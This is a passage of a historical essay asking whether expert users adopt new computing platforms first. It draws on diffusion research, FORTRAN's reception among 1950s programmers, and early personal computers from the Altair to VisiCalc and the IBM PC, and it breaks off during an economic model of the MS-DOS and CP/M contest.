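# Platform shifts in computing and why expert users tend to adopt first

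## What a platform shift is and who counts as an early adopter

A computing platform is hardware or software on which other people build and run their own programs or services. Microsoft Windows is a platform because thousands of companies write programs for it. The web and the iPhone are platforms too. A platform shift is a period in which new software, investment and users move from one dominant platform to another. The technology industry usually describes its history as a series of these shifts, from the mainframe (a large central computer that a whole organisation shares) to the personal computer, then the web, then the smartphone, and now generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request).

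In several of these shifts, people with technical skill used the new platform years before the public did. Some investors and analysts treat this as a rule. In 2026 people also apply it to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human input. If the rule holds, other people will later adopt the habits that software developers have today. Testing the rule requires definitions of "platform shift", "expert" and "first".

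### The usual list of platforms

The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *AI eats the world*, says a platform shift arrives every 10 to 15 years. Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, gives rough dates for these shifts: mainframes in the 1960s and 1970s, PCs in the 1980s, the web in the 1990s, and smartphones in the 2000s and 2010s. According to Evans, innovation, investment and company creation move to the new platform during a shift, and new gatekeepers appear. The old platform generally survives, as Wilson (2026) stresses in *AI Eats the World*, a write-up of one of Evans's talks. Some banks, for example, still run mainframes.

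The list is a convention, so a forecast based on "the last four shifts" depends on which four cases someone chose. It skips the minicomputer, which many laboratories and departments used between the mainframe and the PC, and its author does not always keep to it. One slide in Evans (2025), *AI Eats the World*, goes from mainframes to PCs to "software as a service" (programs that companies rent over the internet) to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The slide shows how many applications a company uses, from one on a mainframe to 400 or 500 rented ones, so the smartphone hardly matters there. Evans and Torenberg (2025), in *AI Eats the World*, also leave open whether AI belongs on the list at all, or is closer in scale to electricity or to computing itself.

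Those four cases also all succeeded. Evans reminds his audience that many ideas on each platform failed, including PointCast (a program that sent news to idle office screens), VRML (a format for three-dimensional web pages) and WAP (a cut-down web for early mobile phones). Experts may have adopted the failures as early as they adopted the successes. Anyone who looks only at successful platforms and finds experts among their first users therefore risks selection bias, the error of drawing a rule from cases chosen because they succeeded.

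### Two versions of the claim

In March 2013, Chris Dixon made the boldest version of the claim, predicting that the smartest people's weekend hobbies would fill everyone else's working week ten years later (Dixon 2013, *What the smartest people do on the weekend is what everyone else …*). His evidence is that hobbyists in garages and dorm rooms started the PC, the web, blogs and most open-source software. He reasons that business people "vote with their dollars" and mostly want a return soon, while engineers "vote with their time" and mostly want to invent something interesting. Hobbies show what able people work on when the work doesn't have to make money.

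Dixon was by then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that could use such a rule, and he called it only a good bet. He did not count how many hobbies led nowhere. Another investor, Feld (2013), replied in *What Do You Do on the Weekends* that he had long asked company founders that question and found the answers fascinating and occasionally very confusing. His own answer included writing, reading and running long distances. Anyone forecasting with Dixon's rule has to decide beforehand which hobbies count, and the forecast depends heavily on that decision.

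Evans offered a narrower version in *AI Eats the World?*, a June 2026 interview on The a16z Show that was partly about why coding became the first breakout use of AI. Evans said that people first used PCs to make computers, and now they use language models to make software.

The two versions sound alike but make different claims. Dixon is talking about leisure, and he predicts that the public will follow. Evans is talking about what the first users make. He says people who build a technology find uses for it in their own work before anyone else does, which doesn't imply that the public will adopt it later. For example, a better lathe sells first to people who make machines, and most households never buy one.

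### Which experts, and first at what

An expert user here is someone with the technical skill to use, repair or extend a platform before it is finished. This includes at least three groups, whose reasons for adopting have little in common. Hobbyists use the platform in their free time and can stop whenever they like. Professional programmers have work to deliver, often with tools their employer picks. Specialists in other fields may have no interest in computers but have a problem that only the new platform solves. In one slide, Evans asks the audience to imagine an accountant seeing the first software spreadsheet, and then a lawyer seeing it and thinking "very cool, but…". Both are highly trained, but only the accountant has columns of figures to recalculate.

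Another distinct category is the expert in the old platform, someone whose skill and standing depend on technology that the new platform may replace. A programmer can be both an expert user of the new platform and an expert in the old one, and so have reasons both to adopt the new platform and to resist it.

"First" is also ambiguous. It can mean first to use, first to be enthusiastic or first to benefit, and evidence for one of these is often taken as evidence for another. People at work often use technology without being enthusiastic about it. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook on how new ideas spread, separates choices that individuals make for themselves from choices that someone in authority makes for them. In his example of the latter, the president of an electronics company decided that all male employees should wear white shirts and dark suits. Every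 man in the building adopted the white shirt, but this is little evidence of what any of them thought of it. Rogers also describes choices that depend on an earlier one, as when a professor cannot take up word processing until the head of department buys the machine. In such cases, the first users are the people with access.

Benefit is the hardest of the three to observe. The first users put up with faults and a high price, and later users get a cheaper and better product. The most famous study of early adopters is a good example of how much use and benefit can differ.

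### Hybrid corn in Iowa

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. Much of the research on it descends from a 1943 article about hybrid seed corn by Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, two rural sociologists at what is now Iowa State University. According to Rogers, hybrid corn yielded about 20 per cent more per acre than the varieties it replaced and withstood drought better. But the seed lost its vigour after one generation, so farmers who had always saved seed from their best plants now had to buy it every year.

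In 1941 the researchers interviewed 259 farmers in two small communities. They asked each farmer when he had first heard of hybrid corn, who had told him about it, when he had adopted it and how much of his land he had planted with it each year. They also asked about age, schooling, income, farm size and trips to Des Moines, the state's largest city. All but two adopted the seed between 1928 and 1941. Adoption reached only 10 per cent by 1933, jumped to 40 per cent by 1936, and then slowed as fewer farmers were left to adopt. The cumulative total forms an S-shaped curve. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, a longer bulletin by Ryan and Gross on the same research, adds that some farmers were using the seed ten years or more before others.

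The earliest adopters had bigger farms, higher incomes and more schooling, and they went to Des Moines more often. The typical farmer heard about the seed from a salesman, but neighbours usually persuaded him to adopt it. Salesmen mattered more to early adopters, and neighbours to late ones. Even with such a productive seed, the average farmer took about nine years to adopt it after first hearing of it. Farmers usually began with a small trial plot, and the average farmer took three or four years from that first planting to sow all his corn land with the seed. The date of adoption for a technology can therefore differ by years, depending on whether the researcher counts the trial plot or the whole farm.

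The study relied on farmers' memories of decisions made up to 13 years earlier, and Rogers faults it for never asking the farmers which of their neighbours they had learned from. Sutch (2008) raises a more serious challenge in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, which re-examines the state's field trials for 1926 to 1940. Hybrids beat the old varieties by at least 1 per cent in all but two of 166 comparisons, but Sutch concludes that they still had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He attributes early adoption to a sustained campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it. In his account, the droughts of 1934 and 1936 brought in the later adopters.

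Sutch's argument fits the finding that salesmen had more influence on early adopters than on later ones. If he is right, it is unclear whether the first farmers to use hybrid corn were also the first to gain from it, and their schooling and income may reflect whom the campaign reached more than who was best at judging the seed.

### Rogers's five categories

The everyday phrase "early adopter" comes from Rogers, who developed a general scheme from curves like the Iowa one. He observed that adoption dates tend to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He divided the curve at the average date and at whole standard deviations on either side of it. A standard deviation measures how widely the dates spread around the average.

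| Category | When they adopt | Share of adopters | Rogers's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the average | 2.5% | Venturesome |
| Early adopters | Between one and two before | 13.5% | Respectable |
| Early majority | Up to one before | 34% | Deliberate |
| Late majority | Up to one after | 34% | Sceptical |
| Laggards | More than one after | 16% | Traditional |

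These percentages come from the shape of the bell curve, not from counting adopters. Any bell curve cut at those points gives the same figures, apart from a little rounding. Rogers himself calls the division "only a conceptual device", compares it to splitting society into upper, middle and lower classes, and notes that there are no pronounced breaks between categories.

Two consequences matter for forecasting. As Marketing Dictionary's *Adopter Categories* points out, the percentages are shares of the people who actually adopt a product, and not of everyone who might. A gadget that sells ten thousand units and then dies has its innovators, its early majority and its laggards, all within the ten thousand. And nobody can work out the average date until adoption is more or less complete. To call today's users of a product "early adopters" is already to assume that a majority will follow. (Forecasting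 methods such as the Bass model, which estimates the whole curve from its first few years, are attempts to get around this.)

Rogers defines innovators as the first people to adopt a product, so "innovators adopt first" is true of every product by definition. "Experts adopt first" could be false, and it can be tested, because an observer can identify experts by their training or skill without knowing when they adopted, and then check the date.

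Rogers says that innovators need money to absorb a loss and "the ability to understand and apply complex technical knowledge". This finding describes people who adopted early, so it doesn't show that most people with technical knowledge adopt early. He makes the same point about wealth, noting that many rich farmers are not innovative even though innovative farmers tend to be rich.

The anthropologist Frank Cancian proposed an exception to researchers' long-held assumption that farmers of higher social and economic position adopt new methods earlier. He argued that while a method is still uncertain, farmers somewhat below the middle should try it before those somewhat above, because they have less to lose. Cancian reanalysed data on more than 6,000 farmers and found the predicted pattern in 23 of 49 data sets. This is weak support for his theory, but it was enough for Rogers to conclude that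 the older assumption was no longer safe. Experts in an old platform also have something to lose, so we can't assume that they will adopt a new one early.

### Lead users and the chasm

Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered early users from the manufacturer's point of view. When companies ask ordinary customers about future products, the answers tend to describe existing ones. *Lead Users* (von Hippel, 1986) proposed that companies instead study a minority, called lead users, as a "need-forecasting laboratory". *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) sets two conditions for being a lead user. First, lead users face needs that will become general in a market, but months or years before most of it does, so they already have experience of circumstances that others will meet later. Second, they stand to benefit significantly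 from a solution, which gives them a motive to build something themselves that a manufacturer can then learn from.

The term "lead user" is more useful than "early adopter" for thinking about experts because it includes a reason to adopt early. It covers the accountant with the spreadsheet but not the lawyer. The first condition still depends partly on hindsight, since a person with a strong and unusual need is a lead user only if that need later becomes common. Von Hippel deals with this by having the researcher name a trend before looking for the people at the front of it, so the method depends on choosing the right trend. In a trial with designers of electronic circuit boards, the trend was packing more components onto each board.

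The same work helps to explain why expertise can slow people down. Von Hippel cites a 1942 experiment in which one group learned a complicated formula for measuring water with three jars. When a simpler method would have worked, 81 per cent of that group still used the formula, while nobody in a group that had never learned it did. He argues that lead users are no freer of habit than other people, but that they formed their habits under conditions the rest of the market has yet to meet. The habits of an expert in the old platform come from conditions that may be about to disappear.

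Even when experts adopt first, others may not follow. The marketing consultant Geoffrey Moore named this problem in his 1991 book *Crossing the Chasm*. The chasm separates enthusiasts, who accept an unfinished product for what it might do, from practical buyers, who want a proven one. Moore placed it between Rogers's early adopters and his early majority. Practical buyers look for recommendations from other practical buyers, so praise from enthusiasts does little to persuade them, and a product can sell well for a year or two and then stall.

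Moore's chasm seems to conflict with Rogers's view that adopters form a continuum. The two are easier to reconcile if the chasm describes products that stop spreading, since Rogers's curves mostly come from innovations that spread fully. Rogers himself reports a case in which the first adopter didn't lead others to adopt. Richard Carlson studied how a new way of teaching mathematics spread among the 38 school superintendents of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The first adopted it in 1958, but he travelled widely outside the area, and none of the other 37 talked with him. Adoption took off only in 1959 and 1960, after a close group of six superintendents adopted the method, including the three their colleagues listened to. By the end of 1963, all 38 had adopted it.

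## Compilers in the 1950s: programmers as first users and first sceptics

A compiler is a program that translates formulas or other readable statements into instructions a computer can carry out. Before compilers, programmers wrote those instructions themselves, which made them experts in the old platform and the people best placed to try the new one. A few of them built the first compilers. Most of the others doubted that a compiler could do the job well, but many of these doubters changed their practice within about a year of seeing a good one.

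### Programming by hand

A computer can perform only the operations its designers built into it, such as adding two numbers or storing a result. In the early 1950s most programmers specified these operations one at a time, as numbers or as short codes that stood for numbers. Each model had its own set of operations, so a program written for one model would not run on another.

Grace Hopper, a mathematician, programmed the US Navy's Mark I computer during the Second World War. In *Keynote Address* (1978), she recalled that at her next job she worked in octal, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, and that her chequebook wouldn't balance for three months because she had sometimes subtracted in octal. She also recalled that programmers reused one another's work by copying it by hand. They had to adjust every memory address as they copied, and often made mistakes in both the copying and the sums.

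Take the statement `A = B + C` in FORTRAN, the language that made compilers popular. It tells the computer to add B and C and to call the result A. On the IBM 704, a large scientific computer that IBM announced in 1954, the same step takes three instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| CLA B | Clear the accumulator (where the machine does its arithmetic) and put B in it |
| FAD C | Add C |
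| STO A | Store the result in the memory location for A |

John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, reports in *Automatic Programming* (1958) that each FORTRAN statement produced an average of about seven machine instructions. His papers and talks are the main source for the project's history.

A programming language is a platform because people can build their own programs on it without knowing much about the machine underneath. Backus called FORTRAN a "synthetic" machine, which a programmer could judge like a real one, by how easy it was to program and how fast it ran. A FORTRAN program could also move to any computer with a suitable compiler. By late 1958, about 265 sites with a smaller IBM computer, the 650, had asked for software that would accept FORTRAN programs. Backus writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that the designers had no idea that nearly identical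 languages would run on more than one IBM model.

### From A-0 to FORTRAN

Hopper wrote her first compiler, A-0, between October 1951 and May 1952, while working on the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. She later said that people today wouldn't call it a compiler. The programmer wrote a "call word" for each ready-made routine the program needed, followed by the routine's inputs and outputs. A-0 then fetched the routines from a library, corrected the addresses and joined everything into one program, automating the copying and adding that programmers did badly.

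Hopper took 200 copies of her paper on compilers, *The Education of a Computer*, to a conference in Pittsburgh in 1952 and brought about 100 of them home. The paper's stated aim was to replace the human brain "as far as possible" by a computer, which may have worried an audience of programmers. A-2, a later version of her compiler, had a simpler notation and gained users at the chemical company DuPont, the Army Map Service and the Census Bureau.

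Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager in late 1953, mainly on grounds of cost. A computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging (finding and fixing errors) took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. His 1958 paper puts programming and debugging at a half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem. The upper figure follows if the centre spends equal amounts on programmers and the computer, and debugging takes half the computer's time. He expected the share to grow as computers became cheaper. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) puts problem preparation at about two-thirds of the cost for most scientific and engineering work. All these estimates come from people who had a compiler to promote.

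IBM approved the project without asking for a formal budget. The team published its design in November 1954 and expected to finish the compiler in about six months. It kept giving the same estimate until April 1957, when it released the system. By then the compiler had about 25,000 instructions and had taken about 18 person-years of work.

### Why programmers expected slow programs

In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704. Most of the listeners were sceptical, especially of the claim that a compiler could produce programs as fast as hand-coded ones. Backus said in *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk, that their scepticism "was not really unreasonable".

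The programmers' scepticism came from experience. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, at a time when running a computer was very expensive. Some of these systems were also awkward tools for clerical work, with many exceptions to remember, although enthusiasts had described them as almost human in their understanding of the user. Backus knew the problem well because he had written one of the slow systems himself.

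The 704 made inefficient compiled code a bigger problem. Older machines had no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so programs had to do it in many slow steps, which made inefficiency elsewhere hard to notice. The 704 did the same arithmetic about ten times faster. Suppose a job on an older machine spends 90 minutes on floating-point arithmetic and 10 minutes on everything else. A compiler that doubles the time spent on the other work makes the job only 10 per cent longer. If the new machine cuts the arithmetic to 9 minutes and leaves the rest unchanged, the same doubling turns a 19-minute job into a 29-minute one, which is more than 50 per cent longer.

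Backus's team took the objection seriously. They believed that if FORTRAN programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones in the first months, customers might well reject it, so they treated designing the language as the easy part and spent most of their effort on the compiler.

### How FORTRAN produced fast programs

The team's answer was optimisation, in which the compiler rearranges a program to give the same results in less time. Many scientific programs work through large tables of numbers. Suppose the computer stores a table of 20 rows and 20 columns one column after another. To find an entry from scratch, the machine has to multiply the column number by 20 and then allow for the row. But a good programmer moving along a row knew that each entry lay 20 places from the last, so a single addition was enough. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller wrote a part of the compiler that analysed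 the program's loops and used this shortcut wherever a loop controlled the row and column numbers.

Another part dealt with index registers, which help a computer step through a table. The 704 had only three. The compiler first produced a program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. It then simulated the program to estimate how often each section would run, and used the estimates to assign the three real registers with as few transfers to and from memory as possible.

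The FORTRAN compiler's output often astonished the team. They sometimes thought the compiler had made a mistake, until they studied the program carefully and saw that it was correct. According to Backus, later compilers did not match this level of optimisation until the mid to late 1960s. He reported in 1958 that users found FORTRAN programs about as fast as handwritten ones.

The first version also compiled slowly and gave obscure error messages, one of which described a missing parenthesis as a "non-zero level reduction". Programmers accepted these faults, which suggests that their objection to the speed of compiled programs had been sincere.

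### The "priesthood"

Backus also had a less flattering explanation for the resistance. In *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976), he wrote that many programmers saw themselves as a "priesthood" whose skills were too complex for ordinary people. They welcomed simple aids that removed drudgery, but met plans to open programming to more people with "hostility and derision". He quotes a 1954 article by J. H. Brown and John Carr, who observed that many professional users strongly opposed even the use of decimal numbers. Hopper similarly recalled that the "Establishment", as she called it, told her that efficient programs had to be in octal and that a computer lacked the imagination to write a program.

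Backus's main example is an algebraic compiler that Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by early 1954. It accepted formulas three years before FORTRAN did, but other programmers almost completely ignored it. Backus blamed the priesthood, but the compiler's limitations could explain the neglect on their own. It ran only on Whirlwind, a one-of-a-kind computer, and made programs about ten times slower. Backus himself says in the same essay that good software for a unique machine could easily stay obscure, and gives an example from the University of Illinois.

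Backus was also writing some 20 years later, after winning the argument. He called his impressions "definitely biased" and corrected one of his own memories in the essay. For years he had said that seeing Laning and Zierler's system gave him the idea of using algebra in FORTRAN, until he read a 1954 letter of his that showed his project was already under way. The quotation from Brown and Carr is better evidence for the priesthood because it dates from the time.

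Programmers in the 1950s were divided about compilers, as software developers are about AI tools today. The people who built compilers were also expert programmers, and some of them worked for customers. Roy Nutt, who worked for the aircraft manufacturer United Aircraft, travelled to New York two or three times a week to work on FORTRAN and designed most of its input and output features. His employer was using part of the system by the summer of 1956, months before the general release. United Aircraft closely fits von Hippel's description of a lead user, because it had a lot of calculation to do, stood to gain from a better tool, and helped to build that tool before most other companies wanted it.

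### How quickly the 704 sites switched

In April 1958, a year after the release, a survey covered 26 of the roughly 60 sites that had a 704. Backus reported three results:

- More than half of the sites used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems.
- Many used it for 80 per cent or more of their work, particularly the newer sites.
- Almost all of them used it for some of their work.

He separately estimated that FORTRAN was producing more than half of all the machine instructions for the 66 computers at these 60 or so sites. This doesn't mean that programmers spent half their time on FORTRAN, since one statement produced several instructions.

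This adoption was very fast compared with the nine years the average Iowa farmer took to plant hybrid corn after hearing of it. It is also some evidence against the priesthood theory. If programmers had mainly wanted to protect their status, a compiler that worked should have worried them more than one that didn't, but their interest grew as soon as the full system began producing working programs. The heavier use at newer sites could mean that people with less invested in the old methods switched more readily, although newer sites also had fewer old programs to maintain.

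But the survey counted sites, not individual programmers' opinions, and some of the managers who paid for the computers may have made the decision. When asked in 1978 why a sceptical audience had adopted FORTRAN so fast, Backus said that "mainly it was economics" (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*). The Service Bureau Corporation, a contract-programming company, had found that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as without it. Some programmers still held out. JAN Lee, who chaired the session, admitted that in 1959 he was still "steadfastly resisting".

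### Engineers and scientists start to program

One of the FORTRAN team's goals was to let engineers and scientists write their own programs. The language suited them because its statements looked like the algebra they already used and its manual was only 51 pages long.

George Ryckman's *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* describes the adoption of FORTRAN at the General Motors Research Laboratories, where he supervised computer operations. The laboratories had 15 to 20 full-time programmers, who couldn't keep up with demand. Managers hoped FORTRAN would make these programmers more productive, but thought it more important that other groups could learn to program. By the end of 1957, eight months after the compiler arrived, FORTRAN accounted for 40 per cent of the load on the laboratories' 704. Some of this was old work the programmers had converted, but more came from the other groups.

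General Motors also measured the savings and found that FORTRAN reduced programming and coding effort by a factor of five to ten, and the total cost of a typical job, including computer time, by a factor of two and a half. These figures are more convincing than IBM's because they come from a customer, although Ryckman reported them two decades later. He added that the savings soon meant less in practice because people began to write larger and more complex programs.

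The 1954 design report predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which would have reduced the need for programmers. But according to The Computer Boys, a website on the history of the profession, the United States had at least 100,000 programmers by 1967, up from none in 1945, and industry observers thought it needed another 50,000 immediately. Compilers don't account for all of this growth, since computers were also becoming cheaper and more common. But the count leaves out most of the engineers and scientists who wrote FORTRAN as part of another job, so it understates how many people had learned to program.

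## The personal computer: from hobbyists to offices and homes

FORTRAN let more people write programs, but the computers that ran them still belonged to companies, universities and governments. That began to change in 1975 with the first popular microcomputer. A microcomputer used a single chip for processing, which made it small and cheap enough for one person to own. Most of the first buyers were electronics hobbyists. Accountants and managers started to buy microcomputers in large numbers around 1980, and by 2000 half of American households had one.

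*From ACS to Altair* (2025), part of an online history of the personal computer, describes a recurring sequence in which scattered hobbyists develop an idea until they can sell it, small companies spring up to serve other hobbyists, and eventually a few companies grow large enough to cut costs and drive out the rest. Bicycles, cars, aeroplanes and radio broadcasting all developed roughly this way. This list has the same selection bias as the usual list of platforms, but the personal computer's history is well documented, and the records show what the hobbyists contributed and where other people took over.

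### The Altair 8800

The Altair 8800 appeared on the cover of *Popular Electronics* in January 1975. MITS, a small company in Albuquerque, New Mexico, sold it as a kit for about $400. The kit included an Intel 8080 processor, a case with switches and lights, and 256 bytes of memory, enough to hold about two sentences of English. It had no keyboard, screen or disk drive. To run a program, the owner entered it one byte at a time on a row of switches, then read the result from the lights. Switching the machine off erased its memory.

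According to *Microcomputers* (2025), the kit took hours to assemble and the finished machine often didn't work. It also needed expensive additions to run BASIC, a simple programming language that most hobbyists wanted. *Creative Computing* (1984) put the price of a kit computer that could run BASIC at about $1,900, including extra memory, a cassette recorder and a terminal. A small new car cost about $2,300 at the time.

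Demand for the Altair 8800 surprised its maker, MITS. Ed Roberts, the company's owner, expected to sell hundreds, and in Make's *the kit that launched the tech revolution* an acquaintance recalls telling him to expect a few hundred at most. MITS sold more than 5,000 in the first year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Altair 8800*, mostly to hobbyists willing to put up with the machine's switches and lights.

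### The Homebrew Computer Club and the missing parts

On 5 March 1975, 32 people met in a garage in Menlo Park, California, for the first meeting of what became the Homebrew Computer Club. Fred Moore, the editor of the club's *Newsletter* (1975), described the evening in its first issue. Six people already had a home-built computer running, and several had ordered an Altair. One person had visited MITS and reported that it had shipped about 1,500 Altairs but would supply no accessories until it caught up with its orders. The group argued briefly about whether to write numbers in octal or hexadecimal, until someone pointed out that it makes no difference to a person setting switches by hand. They talked about buying parts in bulk, cooperating on software and sharing their experience of hardware design. As the meeting broke up, one member held up a processor chip, asked who could use it, and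 gave it away.

They also discussed what people would do with a computer at home, including text editing, games, music, small-business work and control of the heating and lawn sprinklers. Some of these uses became very popular, but nobody at the meeting could have known which would persuade other people to buy a computer. The editor expected that most uses would be ones "no one has thought of yet".

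These hobbyists fit Dixon's picture of weekend inventors, but they had learned much of what they knew at work. Many of those at the first meeting worked as engineers, according to heise's *Missing Link*. One of them, Len Shustek, worked at SLAC, a physics laboratory at Stanford, and helped arrange for the club to meet there, as he recounts in *Len Shustek on the Homebrew Computer Club*.

Hobbyists soon started companies to supply what the Altair lacked. MITS's own memory boards didn't work, so Bob Marsh, a Homebrew regular, co-founded a company that sold working ones. Programs could be saved on paper tape with a Teletype, a kind of electric typewriter, but one might cost $1,000. In February 1976 Don Tarbell, an engineer in Los Angeles, began selling a $100 kit that connected the Altair to an ordinary cassette recorder for storage. These products were possible because Roberts had left open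 slots in the case for extra circuit boards. History of Computer Communications counts 50 hardware companies that entered the market in 1976.

Gary Kildall, who taught computer science at a naval college in Monterey, is a clear example of von Hippel's lead user. He wanted to write programs on the same microcomputer that would run them. By 1974 he had a processor kit, a used disk drive and a Teletype, but nothing to move files between disk and memory, so he wrote a program to do it. He thought of selling it only afterwards. The program, CP/M, became the standard operating system for hobbyists' machines, partly because Kildall put all the code that depended on a particular computer into one small section that others could easily rewrite.

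In *An Industry of Enthusiasts*, Haigh describes early personal computers as "almost entirely useless" and argues that users did most of the work of making them practical. Enthusiasts also founded the first computer shops, trade shows, user groups and magazines. Manufacturers had little market research and few good ideas about what ordinary people might do with the machines.

IMSAI, led by a former IBM salesman, tried to skip the hobbyists and sell to offices, but better hardware and a business-like name weren't enough. In 1976 it advertised its copy of the Altair as a rugged industrial computer for business, but hobbyists bought it and few businesses did. The programmer Alan Cooper wrote an accounting program for it, but his software business made only about $50,000 in its second year. IMSAI's next machine, in 1977, had a screen, a keyboard and two disk drives, but it also had many faults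 and no application software for businesses.

### Gates's letter and the spread of software

Bill Gates and Paul Allen, aged 19 and 22, wrote a version of BASIC for the Altair in early 1975. They had no Altair, so they tested it on a simulator that Allen had written for a larger computer at Harvard. Many hobbyists then copied the program's paper tapes and passed them around. The following February, Gates (1976) accused most hobbyists of theft in *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*. He wrote that fewer than 10 per cent of Altair owners had bought BASIC, and that the royalties came to less than $2 for each hour spent writing it. He argued that nobody could afford to do professional work for nothing.

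The letter is good evidence that software spread quickly from hand to hand, but not of how much copying there was. Gates had an obvious interest in the matter, and his figure covers all Altair owners, many of whom had too little memory to run BASIC. Ten per cent of 5,000 owners is 500 people, and Gates had heard from "hundreds" of users, so his figures can't show what share of users had paid.

Hobbyists had reasons to copy software besides saving money. Many had used larger computers, whose users commonly exchanged programs for free. *Networks and innovation in a modular system* (Langlois and Robertson, 1992) traces the start of software piracy to MITS's attempt to tie sales of desirable software to its inferior memory boards.

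Gates and Allen's company, then called Micro-Soft, soon got around the dispute by licensing BASIC to computer manufacturers for a flat fee. The manufacturers usually included it with their machines at no extra charge. MITS paid $31,200 for the version on one of its later models. Buyers of new machines could then start programming without copying anything, but the machines were still mainly for people who wanted to program.

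### How VisiCalc sold the Apple II to offices

In 1977 three companies brought out computers for people who didn't want to build their own: the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the Radio Shack TRS-80. The Apple II came in a neat plastic case with a keyboard. Apple's founders had disagreed about how open to make it. Steve Jobs thought expansion slots were unnecessary, but Steve Wozniak, a hobbyist, insisted on including them and publishing the technical details. Wozniak got his way, and the Apple II had eight slots.

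VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, brought them into offices. According to *The Story of VisiCalc*, Dan Bricklin got the idea as a student at Harvard Business School, while watching a presentation of a financial model on a blackboard. Changing one entry in the model meant rewriting the entries that followed from it. For example, a manager who plans a year's sales on paper and wants to see the effect of raising the price from $10 to $11 has to recalculate 12 monthly revenues, 12 monthly profits and two annual totals. Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc to do this automatically. Each cell in its grid could hold a number or a formula, and changing the price updated all 26 results.

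Bricklin had planned to write it for a small computer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the largest maker of minicomputers. According to *VisiCorp History*, a first-person account by someone at the program's publisher, the publisher persuaded him to use the Apple II instead and lent him one. The Apple II let software write directly to screen memory, so the program could redraw the grid quickly.

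VisiCalc went on sale in October 1979 and was available only for the Apple II for its first year, so an accountant who wanted the $100 program had to buy a computer that cost about $2,000. This was still cheap for office equipment. Langlois and Robertson estimate that by the early 1980s a $3,500 microcomputer could do the work of a $10,000 word processor and also keep accounts like a $100,000 minicomputer. The accountant didn't need to know how to program, since writing a formula in a cell was close to what accountants already did on paper.

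Computing insiders may have underrated VisiCalc. In 1979 its publisher demonstrated it privately to Jobs, Wozniak and other leading figures and asked each what to charge. *VisiCalc 1979*, another first-person account, reports suggestions from $25 to $400, mostly at the low end. The insiders may have been thinking of what hobbyists paid for software, while an accountant would have compared the price with the hours of work saved.

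People often call VisiCalc the first killer application, a program useful enough to make people adopt the platform it runs on. The Computer History Museum's *Dan Fylstra* (2004), an oral history of its publisher, credits it with selling tens of thousands of Apple IIs. Apple's revenue partly supports this:

| Financial year | Apple's revenue |
|---|---|
| 1978 | $8 million |
| 1979 | $48 million |
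| 1980 | $117 million |
| 1981 | $335 million |

Apple's financial year ends in September, so the sixfold growth in 1979 came before anyone could buy VisiCalc. The program can't account for the Apple II's early growth, but it can help explain why sales kept growing so fast and why more of the buyers were professionals. At $2,000 each, every 10,000 computers bought to run VisiCalc came to about $20 million at retail prices, a substantial part of the growth in 1980. Word processors and databases added to the demand.

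Fylstra had been an editor at the hobbyist magazine *Byte* before he published the program. The first office users were also experts, but in finance rather than computing. Hobbyists had made the Apple II possible, but these finance experts wanted one for a reason most hobbyists didn't share.

### How the IBM PC reassured companies

IBM introduced its Personal Computer, or PC, in August 1981. IBM already supplied mainframes to large companies, whose data-processing departments knew its salesmen and relied on its support staff. A small machine from this familiar supplier suited Geoffrey Moore's practical buyers better than one from a company founded by hobbyists.

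IBM also let these customers start small, without replacing anything they already had. Gandal, Greenstein and Salant (1995), in *Adoptions and Orphans in the Early Microcomputer Market*, explain that IBM's sales and support network at first treated the PC as an addition to the mainframe. An employee could use it as a terminal, copy data from the mainframe, and work on it in a spreadsheet without waiting for mainframe time.

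Experts in mainframes, the old platform, were harder to convince. In 1983, many data-processing managers were still dissatisfied with what personal computers could do for a business. They had some reason to defend the mainframes they ran, but they also knew what a business system had to handle, and early PCs handled much of it badly.

Langlois and Robertson doubt that IBM's name explains its success. Other large firms with nearly as much prestige failed, including Texas Instruments, the company Apple and other early makers had feared most. DEC lost about $900 million on desktop computers. It designed almost every part of its main model itself, as it had done successfully with minicomputers, and paid too little attention to software. IBM reversed its usual practice. It bought most of the PC's parts from other companies, gave the machine open slots like the Altair's, and let Microsoft license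 the operating system, MS-DOS, to other manufacturers. Those manufacturers sold cheaper compatible machines, which made MS-DOS more attractive to software companies.

The comparison with DEC is persuasive evidence that a respected name wasn't enough. But IBM's name may still have mattered, largely by attracting software. Software companies had more reason to write for MS-DOS if they expected IBM's mainframe customers to buy it.

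### Software and the defeat of CP/M

Gandal, Greenstein and Salant studied why MS-DOS replaced CP/M, the system most early hobbyists used. They began with a mathematical model in which two kinds of buyer, "techies" and "non-techies", choose between two incompatible systems. At first nobody knows which system will attract good software, but by the second period everyone does. In the most relevant version of the model, computers have also become cheaper to make by then.

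Suppose a bare machine is worth *v* to a buyer in each of two periods, and software that would add a further value *U* arrives with probability *q*. Buying now at price *p* gives an expected value of 2*v* + *qU* − *p*. Buying later at price *p′* gives *v* + *U* − *p′* if the software arrives and *v* − *p′* if it doesn't. A buyer who waits usually pays less and can choose not to buy if the software doesn't arrive, but loses one period's use of the machine, worth *v*.

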